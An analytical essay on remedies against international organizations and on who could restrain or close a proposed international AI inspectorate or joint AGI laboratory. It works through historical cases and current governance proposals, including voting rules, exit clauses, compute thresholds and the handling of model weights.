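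The 2008 judgment was probably the most important pressure for this change, because the Council must rely on governments and the EU to freeze bank accounts, and their acts can be challenged in court. Challenging such acts would not have helped the villagers in Gujarat, because the IFC could pay out its loan without any government having to act.

### The debts of the International Tin Council

The International Tin Council bought and sold tin to keep the price stable. Its members were 23 states and the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. On 24 October 1985 it ran out of money and stopped trading, with gross commitments of more than £800 million, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Britain said it would pay its share and urged the other members to do the same, but talks with the banks and metal brokers broke down in March 1986.

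The creditors sued the members, arguing that the Council was only a name under which governments traded, that it had acted as their agent, or that members were liable alongside it under English or international law. In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected all these arguments. A 1972 order had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so the Council had made the contracts and only the Council owed the money. The judges saw no good evidence that international law made members liable, and an English court could not have enforced such a rule without a statute.

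Lord Templeman added a practical argument against holding the members liable. Every creditor would have claimed the whole debt from Britain, which would then have had to recover the rest from governments that might refuse. He pointed out that people who deal with a corporation without asking for guarantees do so at their own risk. Lord Griffiths agreed on the law but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". In his view the members should pay in proportion to what they had put into the tin stock, though only diplomacy could bring that about.

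By January 1990 the known creditors had agreed to accept £182.5 million, of which Britain would pay up to £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990). *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance*, in The Northern Miner, reported that the 36 creditors got slightly more than a third of what they had asked for. Governments paid something even though they had won in court. Britain had offered to pay from the start, and states that want banks to lend to international organizations have a reason not to leave those banks with nothing.

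One creditor also asked the English courts to wind up the Council like an insolvent company. The courts held that they had no power to do so, which left its dissolution to the members. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles similarly limit members' liability. A state is not responsible for an organization's wrongs just because it is a member, but it can be if it accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility.

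### What each kind of claimant could obtain

Consider again the two abuses by the invented Volcano Organization's director-general, the order to close airports and the spiteful alert on H's mountain.

H can ignore the airport order, since a member has no duty to obey an order beyond the organization's powers, but it risks suspension if the other members disagree. It can do much less about the alert. The Volcano Organization is not a UN agency, so H would have to persuade the UN General Assembly to ask for an opinion, then wait perhaps a year. The judges would presume that publishing a warning is within the organization's powers, and H would have to prove the bad motive. Even if it succeeded, it would get no money for the lost tourist season.

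A state can also sue another state that relies on an organization's decision, if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Libya tried this in 1992, when Britain and the United States demanded that it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Security Council imposed sanctions while the Court was considering Libya's request for interim protection. The Court refused the request by 11 votes to 5, because states must obey the Council. In 1998 it held that it could hear the case, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before the Court ruled on whether the Council had acted lawfully.

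A company's position depends on its contract with the organization. A supplier or a bank can insist on an arbitration clause, a waiver of immunity and a guarantee from the members, and with all three it should get its money. An airline that lost a week's flights has no such contract. Even in the United States its suit would probably fail, because closing airports for safety is not a commercial activity. It would do better to sue the government that closed the airport. That government could not easily plead a duty to obey the organization's order if the order was ultra vires.

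An organization's staff often have the best access to judges, since staff tribunals can award them compensation. A person whose own government has acted on an organization's decision may be able to challenge that act, as Kadi did. People harmed directly by an organization usually have only an internal complaints body. The IFC's ombudsman, for example, could criticize the loan but could not order the IFC to pay anyone.

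Individuals, companies and campaign groups cannot bring cases at the International Court of Justice, and a state cannot sue an organization there or request an advisory opinion on its own. Creditors cannot use the English courts to force an insolvent organization into liquidation. India could not have sued the IFC in a national court on behalf of the people in Gujarat, because the IFC's treaty bars its members from doing so.

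## Who could restrain an international AI agency that inspects and sets rules?

As of December 2026, no international body can inspect an AI developer or order one to stop. Researchers and an AI company have proposed such an agency several times since 2023, but they have written much more about its powers than about who could overrule it. If its founders copied the treaties of existing inspectorates, a state that received an unlawful order could get quick relief only from the agency's executive council. Most other remedies would take months and need the votes of governments with no stake in the dispute.

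### What exists now

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss AI governance. The General Assembly resolution that set their terms in August 2025 gave neither of them power to inspect anyone or make binding rules.

Twenty-nine states signed the treaty for China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and 38 had signed by November. Most signatories are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Business Times' *Waico* reported that none of the first 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

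It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, in a decision that Xinhua published. A Chinese spokesman said China was the first to do so, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the treaty's effective date, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

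The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Any state may join. In August the organization was still working out its leadership. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. It is also supposed to train people in developing countries and help them find suppliers.

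Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry describes how a member leaves, what happens if it falls behind on its dues, or who can dissolve the organization. If the treaty has no clauses on these points, the defaults in the Vienna Convention would cover exit and dissolution. There is no default penalty for unpaid dues, though, so the Council could not simply take away a non-paying member's vote.

These gaps matter less for WAICO than they would for an inspectorate, because a member that dislikes one of its standards can probably ignore it. SESEC worries that most members, which have limited technical capacity, may gradually adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. The other members would also have trouble disciplining the organization against the wishes of China, which proposed it, hosts it and is the treaty's depositary.

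### Proposals for inspectors and certifiers

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI in a post titled *Governance of superintelligence*. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. They proposed one limit on its mandate, that it should concentrate on risks to human existence and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The post doesn't cover voting, budgets or withdrawal.

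Of the possible bodies that Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), the closest to an inspectorate is an "Advanced AI Governance Organisation", which would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they did. Ho and colleagues worried that international standard-setting is too slow for a field that moves as fast as AI. Addressing that worry could weaken restraints on the agency, since an easy way to speed it up is to let fewer governments decide.

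*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets international standards. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Other states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries.

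An agency that could only grant or withdraw certificates would have less room to overreach than one that could order a computing centre to close. If it withdrew a country's certificate, each importing state would decide how to respond. Any ban would be an act of national law, which courts could review as European judges reviewed the UN's sanctions on Yassin Kadi. But a small exporting country would suffer badly if the United States or the European Union acted on the agency's judgment, even if every other country ignored it.

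The proposal that would grant the strongest powers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

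The proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the proposal's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

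The chip limit roughly matches the training limits. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored owner of 16 chips could reach 10²² operations, and so break the approval rule, in about a week. Reaching 10²⁴, and so breaking the ban, would take two years.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be only the United States and China, though they could add others. The proposal deliberately limits how many parties are needed to change the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If the two governments have to agree, each can restrain the other, but no third state has a comparable check. According to The Business Times, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but a dialogue has no authority to restrain an agency.

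The thresholds could also change after the treaty came into force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, keeping the same level of protection would mean cutting the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two years. They want to restrict AI research partly so that the limit never falls far enough to require monitoring home computers. But if the research restrictions worked badly, the agency would have a good argument for steadily widening its own powers.

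Except for the two-member council, it is easier to see who would hold power by looking at the existing organizations an agency would probably be modeled on. OpenAI's leaders named the IAEA, and Trager and colleagues drew on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) is another obvious model because it inspects private industry.

| | IAEA | ICAO | OPCW |
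|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Council, with the plenary's approval | Council | Plenary, on the council's recommendation |
| Who can remove the head | No clause | Council decides the method | No clause |
| Who approves the budget | Plenary, by two-thirds | Plenary, by a majority | Plenary, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus |
| How a state leaves | Written notice, with no waiting period | One year's notice | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |
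| How members settle disputes | International Court of Justice, if talks fail | Council, then appeal to the Court or a tribunal | Talks, or the Court if both sides agree |

None of the three treaties has a clause on dissolution.

### An order to close a lawful computing centre

Suppose an AI inspectorate has 120 members, a council with 35 seats and an annual budget of $400 million, and applies the thresholds that Scher and colleagues suggest. Country K has a registered centre with 8,000 chips. Inspectors can visit the centre, which runs only existing models and small training jobs. The director-general misreads its power data as a sign of secret training and orders K to close the centre.

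Scher and colleagues price 16 chips at about $500,000, so the centre's chips cost about $250 million. If the chips last five years, K loses about $1 million for every week they stand idle, not counting lost customers.

The inspectorate also has a reason to hurry. At the speed assumed above, 8,000 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half. If the suspicion were right, the prohibited training would probably be over before the agency's members met to vote.

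K's best chance of restraining the agency is through the council. Under the IAEA's rules, the council could act by a simple majority of the votes cast, so K would need 16 votes if 30 members voted. The council could meet within days, although K might not have a seat on it.

The founders could make this much harder for K by borrowing the OPCW's rule on challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. The OPCW's council can stop such an inspection if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members within 12 hours. In a council of 35, that would take 27 votes, so nine members could keep the order in force by not turning up. The rule makes sense for a visit of a few days, but it would be harsh for a closure that could last for years.

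ICAO's treaty has nearly the opposite rule. A state's appeal suspends most kinds of council decision until the appeal ends. Under that rule, K's centre could keep running for a year or more while judges considered whether it was dangerous. A better rule might be for the closure to take effect at once and lapse after ten days unless a majority of the council confirmed it. Inspectors could use that time to check whether the order was justified, and K would lose about $1.5 million if it was a mistake.

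If the council backed the director-general, K could turn to the plenary. At the OPCW, a third of the members can call a special session within 30 days, while the IAEA requires a majority. In an inspectorate with 120 members, those thresholds would be 40 and 61. K might then need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 40 of 60 if half of the members abstained or stayed away.

Winning the vote might not be enough, because the plenary's powers also differ between organizations. The OPCW's plenary oversees the council and the secretariat, so it could tell them to withdraw the order. The IAEA's plenary could discuss the matter and make recommendations to the council, but not cancel the order.

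K can withhold its dues without asking anyone. If it pays 1 percent of the budget, the agency loses $4 million, which would barely affect its work. A member that pays 22 percent could withhold $88 million, but this would be a poor way to help K, because the agency might save money by postponing the inspections that could clear the centre. The OPCW's cash shortage has held up its work in Syria in much the same way.

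Removing the director-general would probably require two-thirds of the votes cast. Members of the OPCW removed José Bustani by such a vote in less than three months. The order would stay in force after the director-general left, so K would still need the successor to withdraw it. A tribunal might later award the dismissed official compensation.

An advisory opinion would be slower still. Unless the founders had arranged access to the International Court of Justice in advance, K would need the UN General Assembly's permission as well as a majority in the council or plenary. The opinion might then take 7 to 34 months, as the four described earlier did. The Court would presume that the order was within the agency's powers, so K would have to show that there was no dangerous training.

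K could also leave. Its withdrawal would take effect as soon as it gave notice under the IAEA's rule, after 90 days under the OPCW's and after a year under ICAO's. But under Scher and colleagues' plan, the strongest measures apply to states outside the agreement. Members would stop selling K chips and the equipment for making them, and could impose sanctions. They might eventually act to disrupt its AI projects. K would keep its centre for a few years, until the chips wore out.

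| Remedy | Votes K needs | Likely time | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 16 of 30 cast | 1 to 3 weeks | $1–3 million |
| Plenary | 40 of 60 cast | 5 to 8 weeks | $5–8 million |
| Withholding dues | None, but a large contributor must join in | About a year | $50 million |
| Removing the head | 40 of 60 cast | 10 to 13 weeks | $10–13 million |
| Advisory opinion | A majority of the council or plenary | 9 months to 3 years | $37–150 million |
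| Exit | None | Immediate to 1 year | Up to $50 million |

The times are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections. A rich country could bear most of these costs, but a private company that owned the centre might be bankrupt before the Court gave its opinion. The company could sue K's government for carrying out the order, and in some countries a judge might suspend the closure within weeks. Such a lawsuit may be the quickest remedy after the council, but it requires independent courts.

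K could also leave the centre open. The inspectorate has no police, so K's own authorities would have to cut off the power. K would say the order exceeded the agency's powers, the director-general would say it was lawful, and the other members would have to decide whom to believe. If the United States and China sided with the agency, K would probably close the centre whatever the law was. If they did not care, the order might have no effect.

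The case would be harder for K if the agency changed its rules first. Suppose the council lowered the threshold for monitored training and then closed the centre for running a job that had been lawful a month earlier. K could no longer argue that the order was ultra vires, because the treaty would have given the council that power. K would have been outvoted or, if the council had only two members, not consulted.

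### Easy exit against lock-in

Leaving and withholding money are the only two remedies a state can use without winning a vote, and they are also the easiest way to escape inspection. A state that uses them might be an honest country whose computing centre the agency closed unfairly. It might also be training a dangerous system and looking for an excuse to leave, as North Korea left the IAEA when inspectors were pressing it over its plutonium. The treaty has to give both kinds of state the same rights, because nobody can be sure at the time which kind they are dealing with.

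Scher and colleagues' analysis gives some support to lock-in. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. On this view, even a mid-level AI power could undo the agreement by leaving, so the other members have a strong interest in preventing it from leaving.

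Their treaty would also let existing chips keep running so that people could go on using today's AI. They acknowledge that this shortens the time a state would need to break out. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a state that left might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but with the chips still in place it could start training the same day. With 100,000 chips, it could do more than 700 times the prohibited amount of training in 90 days.

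A long notice period helps because inspectors would stay in the country while the other members decided how to respond. Two years would be enough time to negotiate, and a new government might take the notice back, as Hungary's did with its notice to leave the International Criminal Court. Members could also forbid exit for the first few years, as the Food and Agriculture Organization does for four. This would protect members while they were registering their chips and did not yet trust each other. But it would also bind them when they knew least about how the agency would behave.

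The argument for easy exit begins with how much power the agency would have. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralizes AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

If one shares their view of the danger, that is a good argument for having some agreement, but a weaker one for an agreement without a way out. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, but a council of two governments offers little multilateral control. The two would presumably also decide when AI had become safe enough to lift the restrictions, so other members could not know how long they were signing up for.

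A treaty that members cannot leave may also attract fewer of them. In 1948 the US Congress made a right to leave the WHO a condition of joining, and an AI inspectorate would have far more power over its members than the WHO has. The United States and China are the only states whose membership the plan requires.

Long notice periods would bind small states more firmly than large ones. The US memorandum of January 2026 on leaving 66 international bodies (Federal Register, 2026) defined withdrawal from a UN entity as ceasing to participate in it or fund it, as far as the law allows. A powerful government could likewise turn away an AI agency's inspectors and withhold funding without giving notice.

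The members can do more to protect the inspectorate's funding. A reserve of $88 million would let it survive a year without its largest contributor. A 5 percent surcharge on members, or $20 million a year, would build that reserve in a little over four years. But a contributor with a fair complaint would then have to wait a year for its pressure to work. That delay is probably acceptable if the council can cancel a bad order in ten days, but much less so otherwise.

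Members could also end a departing state's duty to follow the agency's rules before its duty to admit inspectors. The state might be free of the rules after 90 days but have to accept inspections for another two years. Honest states would lose little, and other members would get a warning if the departing state began a large training run. But a state that was leaving because inspectors had abused their access would be unlikely to agree to two more years of inspections, and North Korea limited inspections despite a similar duty.

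An emergency exit clause would let a state leave quickly in a few defined cases. The treaty could name events that others can verify, whereas the usual extraordinary-events clause leaves the departing state to judge. For example, a state might be allowed to leave at once if an independent panel found an agency order unlawful and the agency refused to withdraw it. Other members would then have little excuse for imposing sanctions on that state.

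Another ground for leaving might be a rule change that the state had voted against. The founders of the UN, the WHO and the IAEA all made some allowance for this, but it is riskier for an AI agency. The council would be most likely to lower the thresholds after a breakthrough had made small computing centres dangerous, and the states that objected could then leave when the others most needed them to stay. Even though it may have done nothing wrong, a state leaving over a rule change should therefore probably have to give longer notice than one leaving because inspectors had defied a ruling.

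## Who could close an international AI agency that owns the computers and the models?

The members of an international AI agency could vote to close it, but if the agency owned the computers and the models, the states hosting its data centres would also have to switch off the machines or hand them over, and somebody would have to account for every copy of the models. No such agency exists, and proposals for one include very little about how to close it.

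Members have put pressure on international organizations by withholding dues, blocking appointments and in other ways. These methods mostly work because the organization needs something from its members. But an agency that ran the world's most capable AI might not need dues, because it could sell its services. It could also give some of its work to the AI, so blocking appointments or recalling experts would have less effect.

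The agency's most valuable asset would be a file containing its AI model's weights, the numbers that developers set by training the model. A model with ten trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up ten terabytes and fits on one large hard drive.

### The atomic authority of 1946

Governments have discussed an agency of this kind once before. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, advisers to the State Department proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run everything that could lead directly to a bomb. States and companies would keep the safer work.

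*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". It proposes that the charter spread the plants and stockpiles among countries instead. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, which would have similar plants on theirs. According to the report, the seizing state would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. The distribution is also meant to protect everyone if the Authority or the UN collapsed, but the report leaves the rules on voting and closure to the negotiators.

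Building plants abroad would have taken years. The advisers pointed out that the existing plants would stay in the United States in the meantime, leaving it in a favourable position if the plan broke down. This reassured American officials but gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that the Authority must lead the world in atomic knowledge, because this would give it power beyond its legal authority. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, his one major change was to add punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The punishable crimes would include seizing one of the Authority's plants. Baruch warned that a state that did this might have a bomb within twelve months, which left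 little time for debate.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons. On 30 December the commission adopted the American principles by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishments.

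The quarrel was about punishing states, but the veto also affected who could restrain the Authority. The State Department's advisers had suggested that the Security Council might oversee it. The Soviet Union would have had no reliable way to restrain the Authority there, with or without a veto. A veto would have let it protect itself from punishment, but would also have let the United States block any attempt to correct an Authority that favoured American interests. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have been in a small minority on most votes.

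The veto may not have decided the fate of the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 (*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*). The International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, inspects nuclear plants owned by others.

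### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a similar monopoly for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost all the economically useful work people can. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would work at a highly secure site with no internet connection, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers would work in separate groups and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

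The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member states. This makes sense for safety, but it weakens the members' control, because a government cannot object to a dangerous experiment it does not know about. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether the plan is politically feasible, and they give no voting shares, exit rules or closure terms. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium and claims that it would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but that would depend on voting rules that nobody has written.

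Other proposals for a joint laboratory are often called "CERN for AI". *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan to prevent human extinction from AI, includes one. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would allow very high-risk AI only inside a joint laboratory. It also suggests a council for political decisions, an agency to monitor compliance and a separate body to settle disputes, so the laboratory would not judge its own conduct. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), from the same centre, have since written an article about the joint laboratory. If such a laboratory copied CERN's rule on dissolution, any one member, including the host state, could keep it open.

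*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international body that would hold most of the computing power for the most advanced AI in a few secure facilities. The states would keep collective off-switches, and in extreme cases a single state could intervene against the body. Letting one state intervene gives members a last resort that needs no vote, but it also gives any government that feels threatened an excuse to attack the facilities.

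*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sets out the most concrete published terms for such an agency. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an international satellite organization, with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

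| | Atomic Development Authority | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Left to negotiators, with no veto over punishments | Not stated | By shares, with 52 percent for the United States |
| Host states | Many, in strategic balance | One neutral state, or a few laboratories | United States for half the computing power, other founders for half |
| Security | Token guard, small stockpiles | No internet connection, strict secrecy | Off-switches, weights encrypted and held in parts |
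| Closure | Left to negotiators | Not stated | No clause, but a new treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |

Under Forethought's plan, the other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the shares between them, and 10 percent would go to all countries that respected the training limit. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, including to companies, but companies would not get votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

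This restraint on the United States is weaker than it looks. Forethought's draft treaty requires the two-thirds vote but not the founders' separate agreement. The American share of the vote could also rise if the count left out the companies' shares. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone.

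The draft does not list closure as a major decision. Read literally, it would let the United States close the project by itself, while the other members, with at most 48 percent of the vote, could not close it without American agreement. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, since the likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no votes.

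### How Intelsat became a company

Intelsat is the main example of states jointly owning a strategic technology and then giving it up. The United States and a small group of allies founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, in proportion to its expected use of the system, and the rules kept its share above half. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the American share, so some European governments had to agree.

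These terms were interim, and in return the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

By the 1990s Intelsat was losing telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables and competing with regional satellite systems. The Cold War, the main American reason for sharing the technology, was over. In November 2000 the plenary, representing 144 governments, unanimously approved the transfer of almost all Intelsat's assets, debts and operations to a company based in Bermuda (SpaceDaily, *Intelsat Privatization Plan Formally Approved*, 2000). The transfer took place on 18 July 2001, and the telecommunications bodies that had invested in the system received shares in the company.

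The members kept the treaty organization, now called ITSO, to make sure that the company maintained worldwide coverage, served countries that depended on it and gave every customer fair access. *Amendments to the Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009) contains the revised treaty. The director-general can take the company to arbitration on terms set by the plenary. ITSO first used money it had kept from the transfer, enough for twelve years, and was then to be funded through its contract with the company. This protects ITSO from members that withhold dues, but the company pays for its own supervision.

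ITSO has 149 member states and charges them nothing, and its brochure names three officials (ITSO 2026). The satellite company SES bought Intelsat in July 2025 and took on Intelsat's public duties, because the treaty also covers Intelsat's successors.

The treaty also allowed the plenary to end it by a two-thirds vote, effective on the twelfth anniversary of the transfer, in July 2013. The members decided that the company's duties still mattered and kept ITSO going. The treaty has no clause for ending it on any later date.

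The members were slower to protect their most valuable common asset, the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the satellites use. In March 2007 they approved an amendment that lets them give the positions and frequencies to another operator if the company misuses or loses them. It came into force only in January 2017, because two-thirds of the member states had to accept it first (ITSO).

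### What carries over to AI

Intelsat's privatization went smoothly partly because the company still needed radio frequencies, which only governments could provide, and the members kept a claim on them. An AI company would need electricity and chips, but it could run a copy of its model wherever there were enough of both. A body like ITSO, with three officials and a right to arbitration, would have very little power over it.

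Under the revised treaty, a state that holds frequencies for the company and then leaves ITSO remains bound by the relevant rules until another state takes over the frequencies. A similar clause would be worth including in an AI treaty, where it could oblige a departing host state to admit auditors until the chips and weights on its territory are gone.

Intelsat's members turned it into a company, which would be a poor model for closing an AI agency. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to much more capable AI, the first project to build AGI might become in effect a world government, able to disarm other states or stop them from building their own. On this view, a company is the wrong owner, because corporate rules were not designed to govern political power. If the members of an AI agency did as Intelsat's did, they would pass that power to shareholders.

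Renegotiation is another problem. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies had good reason to accept poor terms for a few years. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this bargain over AGI if it expects its lead to grow. Forethought's draft treaty also allows up to five years after AGI to reach a permanent agreement. If Forethought is right to worry about a world government, the states in control would by then have little need to compromise. It would be fairer to renegotiate before AGI, for example when a model passed an agreed test, although members would probably argue about the test.

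### Liquidating an AI laboratory

Suppose the members of a joint laboratory with Forethought's shares agree to close it after two years. It has 400,000 chips, half in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries, 2,000 researchers, and enough cash to pay its debts and the researchers' severance. The chips cost $12.5 billion, at about $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues used. If chips last five years, they are now worth $7.5 billion.

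The chips are the easiest assets to divide. The United States' shares entitle it to $3.9 billion, and it already has $3.75 billion of chips on its territory, so it is owed another $150 million. The other founders are entitled to only $1.1 billion but also hold $3.75 billion of chips, so they must transfer about $2.6 billion, in money or chips, to the United States and the remaining shareholders. The League of Nations' members settled a similar account with credits in the UN's books.

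The researchers are harder to deal with, because they know how to build the models and would have offers from private companies. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that researchers sign contracts not to do similar work after leaving. Once the laboratory had closed, nobody could sue to enforce those contracts unless the liquidators had transferred them to a successor or to the member governments. Paying 2,000 people $400,000 a year to stay out of the field for five years would cost $4 billion, more than half of what the chips are worth.

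The model weights would be the hardest asset to deal with. Under Forethought's draft treaty the project owns its models, so they would need a new owner when the project ended. Copies would exist in the data centres, in backups and perhaps with the companies that trained the models. A host state could hand over the weights and keep a copy.

The members could destroy the weights, but they could not prove that no copy had survived, and destroying them might gain very little time. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 200,000 chips in the United States could repeat a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 58 days. Besides the chips, the American government would need only the code, the data and some of the researchers. The members would therefore have to deal with the chips and the weights together.

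They could instead give every member a copy of the models, but a copy would be far more useful to the United States, with half the chips, than to a member with none. Distributing copies would also spread the technology that the agency was meant to contain.

I think a better option is to seal the weights. Forethought's plan, if technically feasible, is to encrypt them and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that any six could unlock them. The arrangement could continue after the agency closed if a small body survived to check on the key parts, as ITSO survived Intelsat. If the members later wanted to make the sealed copy unusable, four founders would have to destroy their parts, leaving one fewer than needed to unlock it.

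Under a plan like MAGIC, the members would also have to decide whether to keep the ban on training by everyone else. If one treaty contained both the laboratory and the ban, ending the treaty would free every company to start training. The members could avoid this by closing the laboratory and keeping the treaty in force, as the members of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization did when they dissolved the organization but kept its treaty.

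### The host state and the other holders of power

| Who | What they could do without a vote | How soon it would work | What would limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Cut the power or seize the site | Hours | Chips and weights in other countries |
| Shareholding states | Refuse to invest more | Months or years | The agency's own income |
| Chip suppliers | Stop selling new chips | Years | Old chips would keep working |
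| Security staff and contractors | Lock, copy or leak the weights | Hours | Prosecution |

The plenary or the board could order the agency to close, but one of these groups would have to carry it out. This hardly matters in an ordinary organization, because a secretariat without money or a building cannot do much. An AI agency with its own income could continue for as long as its host let it.

Chip suppliers would take the longest of these to have an effect. If a fifth of the chips wear out each year, the agency would still have four-fifths of them a year after supplies stopped. Forethought describes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML as irreplaceable for now. It proposes the Netherlands as one of the founders but not Taiwan, because it wants China to join. Taiwan's government, which has the most influence over chip production, would therefore hold no part of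 the weights and have no access to the off-switches.

The host state is the greatest danger to the agency. Under the International Court of Justice's 1980 opinion, a host state and an organization must consult each other in good faith, but that duty will not stop a government that has decided to take control. Forethought expects this objection and designs its safeguards mainly against the United States.

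One option is to spread the chips across several host countries, as the 1946 plan proposed for nuclear plants. But if the United States hosted half the chips and the other eight founders hosted about 6 percent each, a seizure by every government would leave the United States with eight times as many chips as any other founder. The American advisers of 1946 wanted a balance in which no state gained by seizing plants. Forethought's plan would achieve that only if the eight pooled their chips. Limiting each country to a fifth of the chips would be safer, but the United States would be less likely to join.

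The 1946 plan also relied on a year's warning, but a state that seized a data centre with a working model inside could use the model the same day. Forethought therefore adds off-switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could access. It does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If so, any founder could stop the whole project during an unrelated dispute. If several had to agree, the seizing state would have more time to disconnect the switches.

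Dividing the weights into parts would protect stored models better than running ones, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. A host state might therefore take the weights from a working data centre unless the chips themselves kept them secret.

A small neutral host such as Singapore would be less likely than a great power to use a seized laboratory to dominate others. But it could not defend the site against a great power, and the United States and China might each suspect the other of planning to take it. If the laboratory had only one site, members would have fewer copies of the models to account for when it closed, but they would lose everything if somebody captured it.

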